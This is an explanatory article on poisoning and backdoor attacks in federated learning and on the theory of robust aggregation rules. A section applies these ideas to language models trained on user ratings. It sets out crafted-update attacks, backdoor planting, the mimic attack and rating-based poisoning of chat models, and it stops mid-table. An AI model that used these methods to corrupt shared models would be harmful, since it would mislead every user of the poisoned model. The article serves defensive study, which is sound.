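# Federated learning and poisoning attacks: can many users' updates be pooled safely into one model?

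## How federated learning combines updates, and how it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send back only the resulting change, which a central server merges into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind phone keyboards and photo apps, where the most useful training data includes private messages and sometimes passwords.

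Each participant, called a client, uses its own data to compute an update, which is a change to the model's weights (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine the model's output). The client sends this update to a server, which combines the clients' updates using a formula called the aggregation rule. Keeping the data hidden from the server protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking that an update came from honest training on that data.

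### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical one. The server first picks a sample of clients. If the clients are phones, a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training doesn't slow it down while its owner is using it. The server sends each selected client the current weights and a training program. The client runs some steps of gradient descent on its local data, repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the model's error. Its update is the difference between the new weights and the old. Once enough clients have reported, the server stops waiting for the rest, combines the updates it has received and applies the result to the shared model. It then picks a new sample for the next round.

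Training a model for a phone application usually takes 500 to 10,000 such rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each, and lasts one to ten days. Users do not see the half-trained model. Engineers test the finished model and release it in stages, much as they would a model trained in a data centre.

McMahan and colleagues called their combining method Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, and most later work starts from it. If client *k* holds *n<sub>k</sub>* training examples, the clients in the round hold *n* between them, and client *k* finishes its local training with weights *w<sub>k</sub>*, the new shared model is

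$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k .$$

The fractions add up to 1, so the server gets the same answer by starting from the old weights and adding the weighted average of the updates:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_k - w_{\text{old}}).$$

A client with more data has more influence on the combined model. In the older method, each client computed a single gradient per round, which wastes communication, and phones have limited bandwidth. FedAvg lets each client train more between uploads. For example, a phone with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of ten takes 300 training steps before it sends anything. McMahan and colleagues reported that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

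Averaging the weights of separately trained networks does not always produce a usable model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Every client in a federated round starts from the same weights, so the better result is the relevant one, at least roughly. However, the two digit networks learned from random samples of one dataset, whereas real clients' data differ, since one person's typing is not a random sample of everyone's. The degree to which honest clients' data, and so their updates, differ is usually called heterogeneity. Because of it, an odd-looking update often comes from an honest client.

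### Why a plain average is fragile

Suppose ten clients count equally in the average. For a single weight, nine honest clients send +1 and the tenth sends −19. The sum is −10 and the average is −1, so the weight moves as far as the honest clients' updates alone would have moved it, but in the opposite direction.

An attacker who wants the average of *n* updates to equal a target *U* sends *n* times *U*, minus the sum of everybody else's updates, which here is 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The same calculation works on all the weights at once, so one client can choose the entire new model. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved more generally that if the rule for combining updates is a fixed weighted sum in which every participant has a nonzero weight, a single hostile participant can make it output any vector. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed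 computing, and a Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through malice or failure.

The lemma assumes the attacker knows all the other updates exactly, which a real attacker doesn't. But an estimate is often enough, because an error in estimating the honest total moves the average off target by only that error divided by *n*. If the nine honest clients had sent a total of 10 rather than 9, the attacker's update of −19 would have produced an average of −0.9 instead of −1.

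The size of the hostile update gives the attacker away. In a round of 1,000 clients, if 999 send +1, the hostile one must send −1,999 to bring the average to −1. Norm clipping limits this attack by having the server shrink any update whose length exceeds a fixed limit down to that limit. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule designed to limit the damage from a minority of arbitrary or hostile updates, such as a median (which would be +1 in the ten-client example). Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no single update, protects privacy but makes the −1,999 harder to spot. The weakness of the average matters in practice. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Back to the Drawing Board* that averaging was the only rule that working federated applications used.

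### Phones and institutions

How much one bad client matters depends on how many others there are and how often its turn comes. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, separate cross-device systems, whose clients are mostly mobile devices and may number in the millions, from cross-silo systems, whose clients are organisations, usually no more than a hundred. Avent and colleagues and Shejwalkar and colleagues fill in the contrast:

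| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other personal devices | Hospitals, banks, other organisations |
| Number of clients | Thousands to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Who takes part in a round | A small sample | All, or nearly all |
| How often one client takes part | Probably once, if at all | Every round |
| Clients that drop out mid-round | 5% or more | Few or none |
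| Server can address a client by name | No | Yes |

Suppose a phone system has 10 million devices and samples 1,000 of them in each of 1,000 rounds. With a million places in total, any given phone has roughly a one in ten chance of taking part. A lone hostile phone may therefore never get to send its −1,999. A hostile hospital in a group of ten has a tenth of the influence in every round, and it can adjust its attack as it watches the model change.

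Shejwalkar and colleagues nonetheless think that crafted updates pose little risk in cross-silo systems, because the institutions have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards offer some protection against a bank that might turn on its partners, but less against an intruder who has already broken into the bank's systems.

### What an attacker controls, and what an attacker wants

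Data poisoning means corrupting the training data while leaving the training procedure alone. For example, an attacker might mislabel the photographs on a phone, and the phone's unaltered software then computes an update from them. Model poisoning means sending a crafted update that need not come from any real training. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model poisoning. In that paper, the attacker has taken over the client's learning software and so controls the local data, the training procedure and its settings, and the finished weights before they go to the server. The attacker can also change tactics from one round to the next.

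The −19 above is model poisoning. A data poisoner may be unable to match it, because they can only send updates that some set of data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(*x*, *y*), whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of data will make that slope 50, but a client that writes its own update can enter 50 directly. Avent and colleagues point out that every data-poisoning attack is a special case of model poisoning, since it ends in an altered update. They conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal result showing this.

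Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model poisoning with data poisoning in a simulation of a next-word predictor with 80,000 participants. They tried to make the predictor complete certain sentences with words of the attacker's choosing. Model poisoning succeeded half the time with 8 hostile participants, while data poisoning needed 400 to reach the same rate.

That does not make model poisoning the greater danger in practice, because breaking into a phone's software is much harder than feeding it bad data. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers could realistically control at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. In a system of 80,000 clients, that is 80 data poisoners, far fewer than the 400 needed, and 8 model poisoners, exactly the number needed. These limits come from surveys and conversations with practitioners, not from a count of compromised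 phones, so the exact match doesn't deserve much weight. The danger also depends on what the hostile clients can do, not only on their percentage.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only on certain inputs, while the model otherwise behaves normally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples include an image classifier that labels every purple car a bird. Any honest user's photograph of a purple car activates this backdoor, so nobody has to alter the image. Other backdoors respond to a trigger that the attacker must add to the input, such as a small pattern of pixels. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

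The boundary between untargeted attacks and backdoors can blur, because an attack on one feature of the data affects every input if all inputs have that feature. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy, which the company is probably monitoring, although Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a company with 80% accuracy may have no way of knowing that it should have had 85%. A good backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged, so monitoring accuracy won't reveal it.

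Researchers disagree somewhat about how an attacker would plant a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a single hostile client, selected in a single round, could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task by submitting an update large enough to replace the model. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls such replacement less realistic in practical systems than a backdoor that hostile clients build up over many rounds. If only one client maintains the backdoor, though, later training may gradually overwrite it.

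### When the company holds the data

Companies that make chat assistants and coding tools commonly store their users' conversations on their own servers, and some train on them. Here, learning from user interactions means repeatedly updating a deployed model on its users' conversations, ratings and behaviour, usually with the data held centrally. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on ChatGPT's answers to shape the company's models, and OpenAI has said that its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on that feedback. Training a language model on ratings or comparisons of its answers is called preference tuning.

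Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, can ship a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the model, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests before release. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

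A user of such a product resembles a federated client in the ways that matter most to an attacker. The company admits nearly anyone, cannot reliably tell sincere ratings from strategic ones, and pools all the ratings into a model that everybody uses.

But the user never sends an update. The company computes every gradient itself, so an attacker cannot submit the −19. The user also doesn't receive the weights, whereas a federated client downloads the whole model whenever it takes part. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary user's powers, who chooses the prompt and the rating while the model writes the answer. A data poisoner on a phone has more control, because they can put any text into the training set. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has to get the model to produce the false statement, for instance by asking it to pick at random between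 a true sentence and a false one, and then give the false one a thumbs-up.

The company can also read its training data and look for a thousand copies of the same odd prompt, which a federated server cannot do. But an account may cost much less than a phone, and one attacker can open many fake ones, which security researchers call Sybil accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production federated system already has adequate protection against them, but that assumption would be risky for a free website. Central training also doesn't necessarily give each person equal weight. If the company pools ratings without a cap, someone who rates 500 answers counts 500 times as much as someone who rates one.

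### What the evidence can show

A theorem can cover every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. It can also rule out methods, as Blanchard and colleagues' lemma rules out weighted sums. But theorems rely on assumptions, often about how similar the honest clients are, and Avent and colleagues warn that real learning problems often fail to meet them.

Simulations let researchers see what happens when the assumptions fail. Researchers typically divide a public dataset among simulated clients, make some of them hostile and measure the damage. The results depend heavily on the simulated population. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, earlier work on untargeted attacks used 50 to 100 clients and made 20% to 50% of them hostile. A deployment across a billion phones would have far more clients. A defence that succeeds in a simulation has been shown to work only against the attacks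 tested, and a cleverer attacker may still defeat it.

Experiments on language models are closer to the systems people now use, but they are still small. Hillel and colleagues worked mainly with a model of 7 billion weights, and in their test with invented facts they trained it on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. A test like this can show that ratings can plant a false fact, but it is harder to determine how many ratings that would take in a large company's pool.

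Reports from deployed systems cover real users at real scale, but their authors choose what to publish and can include only the attacks that somebody noticed. A working backdoor does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a company that reports no attacks may still have missed one.

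## Theorems on robust aggregation: what the rules guarantee

The theorems on robust aggregation assume that Byzantine clients may know every honest update and coordinate with one another. The server must still return something close to the honest clients' average, without knowing which clients are honest.

Suppose seven clients each send an update for a single weight. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.03. Two attackers both send −19. The plain average of all seven is about −4.69, so the weight moves more than four times as far as it should, and in the wrong direction.

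### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median handles each weight separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that weight and takes the middle one. Here the sorted list is −19, −19, 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, so the median is 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if the attackers had sent −19 million, because only their position in the list matters. The attack moves the median only one place down the list from 1.0, the median of the honest updates.

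The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the *f* largest and *f* smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where *f* is the number of attackers the rule is set to withstand. With *f* = 2, the server drops both −19s, but also 1.1 and 1.3, because attackers could submit extreme values at either end. The average of the remaining values, 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0, is about 0.92. With 100 clients and *f* = 10, the server drops a smaller share of the values for each weight, 20 out of 100, and averages the other 80.

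Both rules take little computation. For *n* clients and a model with *d* weights, the median takes time proportional to *dn* and the trimmed mean takes time proportional to *dn* log *n*, according to *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023).

### Rules that compare whole updates

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in the same paper as their lemma on weighted sums. Krum treats each update as a single point in *d*-dimensional space. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest others. It then takes the update with the lowest total as the result and discards the rest.

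In the example, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. For 0.95, these are 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1, at squared distances of 0.0025, 0.0225 and 0.0225, for a score of 0.0475. The update 1.0 scores 0.0525, the other honest updates score between 0.07 and 0.26, and each −19 scores about 790. The two attackers are at distance zero from each other, but the other two neighbours of each are honest updates about 20 away. Krum therefore picks 0.95. Its margin over 1.0 is so small that the choice depends on the exact definition of the score. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses a version with more neighbours and unsquared distances, which would pick 1.0.

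Krum compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients. A round with 1,000 clients has almost 500,000 pairs, and each comparison runs over all the weights. Krum also discards nearly everything the honest clients sent. Multi-Krum keeps more of it by averaging the *q* updates with the lowest scores. With *q* = 3 it averages 0.95, 1.0 and 1.1 to get about 1.02, and with *q* = 5 it recovers the honest average of 1.03 exactly. The original method needs *f* to be less than (*n* − 2)/2, which for seven clients means at most two attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts the scoring to work for any *f* below *n*/2, which allows three attackers.

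The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The plain average minimises the total *squared* distance, so an update pulls harder on it the further away it is. Every update pulls equally hard on the geometric median at any distance, so attackers gain nothing by sending an extreme value like −19 million. For a single weight, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 0.95. For many weights, it has no formula, so the server approximates it in repeated steps.

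Distances between whole updates can hide a large error in one weight. Suppose a model has a million weights, and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is then 10. An attacker could copy an honest update and change one weight by 1, a hundred times the usual difference. The altered copy would be about 10.05 from the other honest updates, so Krum might well pick it.

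Bulyan deals with this by adding a second step that works weight by weight. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, moving the update closest to the rule's output into a selected set each time, until the set holds *n* − 2*f* updates. Then, for each weight, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the *n* − 4*f* values nearest to that median. An extreme value in one weight is unlikely to be included in the average. However, Bulyan needs many more honest clients. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), *n* must be at least 4*f* + 3, so Bulyan needs at least seven clients to handle one attacker and eleven to handle two.

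### Centred clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed a rule that keeps every update but limits how far each can pull. The server starts from a guess *v*, normally the previous round's result. It takes the difference between each update and *v*, shortens any difference longer than a limit *τ* down to *τ*, and adds the average of these differences to *v*:

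$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

Suppose *v* is 0.9 and *τ* is 0.5. The honest clients' differences from *v* are −0.1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, all within the limit. Clipping shrinks the two attackers' differences from −19.9 to −0.5 each. The seven differences now average −0.05, so the result is 0.85. No single client can contribute more than 0.5/7, or about 0.07, to the change.

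That result is further from 1.03 than the median was, and the method's proof doesn't cover this case anyway, because it allows at most 10% of clients to be hostile and here 29% are. The proven error bound also contains a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to reduce. The bound describes how the error grows with the share of attackers, but it's not much use for predicting the error's size. Centred clipping is attractive because it takes as little computation as the median and makes some use of every honest update.

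The table collects the results on the seven updates, with the approximate computing costs that Allouah and colleagues and Karimireddy and colleagues give.

| Rule | Result (honest average 1.03) | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −4.69 | *dn* |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 | *dn* |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.92 | *dn* log *n* |
| Krum | 0.95 | *dn*² |
| Multi-Krum, best five | 1.03 | *dn*² |
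| Geometric median | 0.95 | *dn*, plus more for higher accuracy |
| Bulyan | Needs eleven clients | At least *dn*² |
| Centred clipping (*v* = 0.9, *τ* = 0.5) | 0.85 | *dn* |

### A guarantee for the worst case

Sending −19 is a crude attack, and subtler ones do much better against these rules in simulations. A guarantee has to hold for every set of updates the attackers could send. Allouah and colleagues define one that covers most of the rules above. A rule *F* is (*f*, *κ*)-robust if, for any *n* updates and any group *S* containing *n* − *f* of them,

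$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 ,$$

where *x̄<sub>S</sub>* is the group's average. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that average. The right side is *κ* (kappa) times the group's variance, meaning the average squared distance of its members from their own average. The inequality has to hold for every group of that size because any of them might be the honest one. A smaller *κ* is a stronger guarantee.

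The five honest updates in the example have a variance of 0.0276. The median misses their average by 0.08, so its squared error is 0.0064, or 0.23 times the variance. The plain average misses by 5.72, and its squared error is nearly 1,200 times the variance. The attackers could make that ratio as large as they liked by sending bigger numbers, so no value of *κ* works for the plain average.

Chen and colleagues list proven values of *κ* for the main rules:

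- median and geometric median: 4((*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*))²
- Krum: 6(*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*)
- trimmed mean: 6*f*(*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*)²

With two attackers among seven clients, these come to about 11.1, 10 and 6.7. The median is then guaranteed to land within 0.55 of the honest average, whatever the attackers send. In the example, its error was about a seventh of that limit.

Some error is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have *κ* below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), and an example with seven clients shows why. Suppose five clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two are the attackers, the honest updates have zero variance, so the output must be exactly 0. But the attackers might instead be two of the clients who sent 0. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it must output 0 here too. The honest updates are now three 0s and two 1s, with an average of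 0.4 and a variance of 0.24, so the squared error is 0.16. This is two-thirds of the variance, which equals the bound of 2/(7 − 4).

Under the same formula, the lowest possible *κ* rises steeply as attackers approach half of the clients. Among 100 clients, it is 0.125 with 10 attackers, 2 with 40 and 24.5 with 49. No guarantee is possible when half of the clients are attackers. If four clients send +1 and four send −1, either group could be the honest one, and any output is at least 1 away from one of the two averages, even though each group has zero variance.

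When there are few attackers, the median's guarantee is much weaker than the best possible. With one attacker in 100, its proven *κ* is still about 4.1, while the lowest possible is about 0.01. This is because the median of honest updates generally differs from their average, even with no attackers. Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates (itself included) before the server applies its usual rule. In the seven-update example, every honest update becomes 1.03 and each −19 becomes −7.05, so the median now equals the honest average. With one attacker in 100, mixing lowers the median's guaranteed *κ* to about 0.4. Mixing takes about as much computation as Krum, because it also compares every pair of updates.

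### From one round to a trained model

A small error in each round might still add up to a bad model. Allouah and colleagues' convergence theorem limits the total damage. It assumes that each honest client computes an exact gradient on all its data, and that the loss (the measure of the model's error that training reduces) is smooth, meaning that its gradient can't change too abruptly as the weights change. After *T* rounds with an (*f*, *κ*)-robust rule, the server can pick out a model for which

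$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\Delta_0}{T}.$$

Here ∇𝓛<sub>H</sub> is the gradient of the honest clients' average loss. *L* measures how quickly the gradient can change, and Δ<sub>0</sub> is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. *G*² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, so it measures heterogeneity.

The second term vanishes as training goes on, but the first remains, and some such error is unavoidable whenever honest clients' data differ. If their data are the same, *G* is zero and the gradient shrinks to zero despite the attackers. A zero gradient means that small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss to first order. The model may still not be the best one, but even training without attackers can't guarantee that for a neural network.

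Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for training with many local steps, as in FedAvg, with 90*κG*² in place of 4*κG*². As with the 4,000 in centred clipping, the constant is too large for the bound to predict a real system's error.

### Why momentum helps

Clients usually compute gradients on small random batches of data, so their gradients are noisy even if everyone's data come from the same source. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this noise can stop the median, geometric median and Krum from reaching the best model, even with no attackers. In one of their examples, the gradients have a skewed distribution with an average of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, so a server that takes the median will get roughly 1.26 however many clients it has.

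Noise also makes attackers harder to detect. Suppose the honest gradients for one weight average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who sends −0.8 every round is only one standard deviation from the average, so the update looks ordinary. But over many rounds the honest clients' noise cancels out while the attacker's push adds up. Karimireddy and colleagues show that any method that doesn't use information about which client sent what in earlier rounds can be left with a permanent error proportional to the share of attackers times the variance of the noise. This result covers the median, trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and geometric median. Centred clipping uses the previous round's result but doesn't track individual clients, so on its own it has the same weakness.

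Their solution is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta\, m_i + (1-\beta)\, g_i .$$

With *β* = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 gradients and cuts the variance of the honest noise by a factor of about 100, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.1. The attacker who keeps sending −0.8 is now ten standard deviations from the honest average, and a robust rule can limit the damage.

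The proof requires the same clients to be hostile in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the attackers can be different clients in each round, the permanent error returns for every method. Momentum also needs clients that take part repeatedly, since a phone that takes part once has no earlier gradients to average. The theorem therefore suits a small group of regular participants, such as ten hospitals, much better than a network of ten million phones.

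Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out how much error remains with and without momentum. They allow honest clients to disagree more when the overall gradient is large, so that the variance of their gradients may be as high as *G*² + *B*²‖∇𝓛<sub>H</sub>‖². If *σ*² is the variance of the batch noise, the squared gradient that remains after long training is, up to a constant factor,

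$$\frac{\kappa\,(G^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ without momentum, and }\ \frac{\kappa\, G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ with it.}$$

Momentum removes the part of the error due to noise but leaves the part due to heterogeneity. With *κ* = 0.125 and *B*² = 4, the denominator is 0.5, which doubles the error. At *B*² = 8 it reaches zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

Ruan and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same size, so they call their results tight. Their proof uses an artificial aggregation rule that makes as much error as its *κ* permits in every round. Nobody can therefore prove a better general bound from *κ* alone, but a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may do better than the bound.

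Their experiments on handwritten digits fit the theory. With 17 honest clients, similar data and batches of a single example, momentum made the robust rules perform almost as well as plain averaging. When they used batches of 64 and gave the clients very different data, momentum made almost no difference and the robust rules still performed worse than plain averaging.

### The cost of misjudging the number of attackers

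The trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all need a value for *f*, the number of attackers, which is unknown to the server. In the seven-update example, setting *f* to 1 trims one value from each end and keeps a −19. The average of the remaining five is −3.03, not much better than no defence. Setting *f* to 3 leaves only the middle value, 0.95.

Chen and colleagues found that if the server prepares for fewer attackers than there are, training can diverge, with the loss growing without limit. If it prepares for *f̂* attackers and the true number *f* is no higher, training converges, but they found that the lowest *κ* any such rule can have is *f̂*/(*n* − *f* − *f̂*). With seven clients, two of them hostile, preparing for three attackers instead of two raises this minimum from 0.67 to 1.5. If no clients are hostile, preparing for two attackers instead of none raises it from 0 to 0.4, so the protection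 weakens the guarantee even when nobody attacks.

They then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures in ten classes, using 16 simulated clients and the trimmed mean. The attackers sent random numbers. The table gives the accuracy in percent; guessing would give 10.

| Attackers prepared for | None present, very different data | None present, similar data | Four present, very different data | Four present, similar data |
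|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one was disastrous. Overestimating it did little harm when the clients' data were similar, but when the data differed, guarding against seven attackers who didn't exist lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. Sending random numbers is a weak attack, so the rows where accuracy held up show less about how the trimmed mean would do against a skilled attacker.

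Chen and colleagues recommend overestimating the number of hostile clients by as little as possible. That's harder when the server samples new clients each round. If 0.1% of phones are hostile and the server picks 1,000, it gets one hostile phone on average but four or more in about 2% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, a server prepared for three would get more than that about 19 times.

### Why a small error can still carry a backdoor

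These theorems are about the model's overall performance. Chen and colleagues analyze only untargeted attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors "orthogonal" to their analysis, and their companion paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), also covers only overall accuracy.

The definition of *κ* limits the length of the error but not its direction. Suppose a model has a million weights and the honest updates vary in each weight as much as they do in the seven-update example. The variances then add up to 27,600, and even a rule with the lowest possible *κ* for two attackers in seven could return an update about 136 away from the honest average. The definition allows this error to be spread evenly, at 0.14 per weight, or concentrated in 100 weights, at 13.6 each.

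The median and trimmed mean do prevent that kind of concentration, because they limit the error in each weight separately. But an attacker may still be able to push many weights slightly in directions that work together. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, note that the worst-case error of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median grows with the square root of the number of weights, even when the honest updates vary only a little in any one direction. They propose filtering methods that reduce this dependence, but the basic versions take time proportional to at least the cube of the number of weights, which is too slow for a large model. They say that faster versions exist. A smaller error would still not rule out a backdoor, though.

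The convergence theorems don't rule out backdoors either, because they concern the average loss on honest clients' data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor, for example, labels purple cars as birds. If no honest client has a photograph of a purple car, a model with the backdoor can have exactly the same average loss as one without it. Training could therefore reach a gradient of zero, the best result any of these theorems guarantees, with the backdoor still in place.

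## Theorems on diversity: why an unusual user can look like an attacker

In the convergence theorems above, disagreement among honest clients left an error that momentum could not remove. This error remains because a server that receives only updates cannot distinguish an honest client with unusual data from an attacker imitating one.

### The two-case argument

Suppose a model has a single weight, and ten clients each send the value that suits their own data best. Seven send 0 and three send 1. The argument has four premises:

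1. The server wants the average of the honest clients' values.
2. It has no information about who is honest beyond the ten values.
3. A hostile client can send anything, including a value that an honest client might send.
4. As many as three of the ten clients may be hostile.

The right answer is 0.3 if all ten clients are honest, and 0 if the three that sent 1 are hostile. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it gives the same answer. Because the two right answers are 0.3 apart, the server's answer is wrong by at least 0.15 in one of the cases.

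Choosing the number at random doesn't help. Any number's distances from 0 and 0.3 add up to at least 0.3, so the average error is still at least 0.15 in one of the two cases.

*Fixing by Mixing* used a similar pair of cases to prove its lower bound on *κ*, but there the rule had to return exactly 0 whenever the honest clients might all have sent 0. The argument here applies to any rule, so a server can do better only if one of the premises doesn't hold.

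### The heterogeneity floor

Karimireddy and colleagues extended the argument from a single average to a whole training run. Suppose a fraction *δ* of the clients prefer a value *a* and the rest prefer 0. The right answer is *δa* if everyone is honest and 0 if the unusual clients are hostile. The server can't tell these cases apart, so its error is at least *δa*/2 in one of them.

How large this is depends on how far honest clients may differ. Write *ζ*² (zeta squared) for the upper limit on their variance, which the theorems above call *G*². The variance when everyone is honest is *δ*(1 − *δ*)*a*², and setting *a* = *ζ*/√*δ* keeps it just under the limit. The squared error is then at least

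$$\left(\frac{\delta a}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4}.$$

With *δ* = 0.3 and *a* = 1, *ζ*² is 0.3 and the floor is 0.15² = 0.0225. If each client's loss is half the squared distance between the weight and that client's preferred value, the gradient of the average loss is the weight minus the average preferred value. The same floor therefore applies to the squared gradient, the quantity used in the convergence theorems.

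More training cannot lower the minimum error, because the clients would send the same gradients in both cases at every weight the server might try. More data per client only makes the estimate of each client's own value, 0 or 1, more precise. More clients don't help either, since 700 zeros and 300 ones lead to the same error of 0.15.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) raised the lower bound on the squared gradient from order *δζ*² to order *κζ*². With three attackers among ten clients, *κ* cannot be below 0.75, and the median's proven value is 12.25. Karimireddy and colleagues asked how well the best possible rule could do, while Shi and colleagues asked how badly a rule could do if all we know about it is its *κ*. A server using the median may therefore do much better than a *κ* of 12.25 suggests,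 but *κ* alone doesn't guarantee it. The 2026 bound from Ruan and colleagues, given above, covers honest clients who disagree more when the overall gradient is large, to a degree set by *B*².

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) showed in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this kind of disagreement also lowers the number of attackers that any method can withstand. Ruan and colleagues quote the minimum error as of order *fG*²/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*), which grows without bound as the share of attackers, *f*/*n*, approaches 1/(2 + *B*²). That limit is a third of the clients, rather than half, when *B*² = 1, and a tenth when *B*² = 8.

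The minimum error is small when attackers are rare. If 0.1% of clients are hostile, which is roughly what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning on phones, and *ζ*² is again 0.3, the minimum error is about 0.009. But this is an error in the average, to which a small group contributes little, so a server can ignore that group completely and still have a small error.

### What this costs honest minorities

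Suppose the three clients who sent 1 are honest and write in a rare dialect. A plain average sets the weight to 0.3, giving each of them a loss of 0.245 (0.7²/2). As in the earlier seven-client example, a rule with the (*f*, *κ*) guarantee must return 0. The dialect speakers' loss then roughly doubles to 0.5, while the majority's loss falls from 0.045 to 0. A company that tested the model mainly on majority users would therefore think the robust rule had improved it.

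Karimireddy and colleagues observed something similar with handwritten digits and no attackers. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, sorted the images by digit and divided them among the clients, so that most clients held only one or two kinds. Plain averaging reached 99% accuracy, but the median only 80%. They explain that rules scoring below 90% had learned only the two or three most common digits. Those digits made up roughly 75% to 88% of the test images, so the median could score 80% while failing almost completely on most of the others. When each client held a random sample of the same images, every rule scored about 98% or more.

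They also devised the mimic attack, which exploits diversity. Every hostile client copies the updates of one honest client. The server can't filter out the copies without also filtering out the client they copy, and the copies make that client's data look far more common than they are. The table gives accuracy in percent when clients hold different digits. The attack columns come from a shorter training run on equally common digits, with 5 of 25 clients hostile, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two columns. Bucketing is a remedy explained below.

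| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
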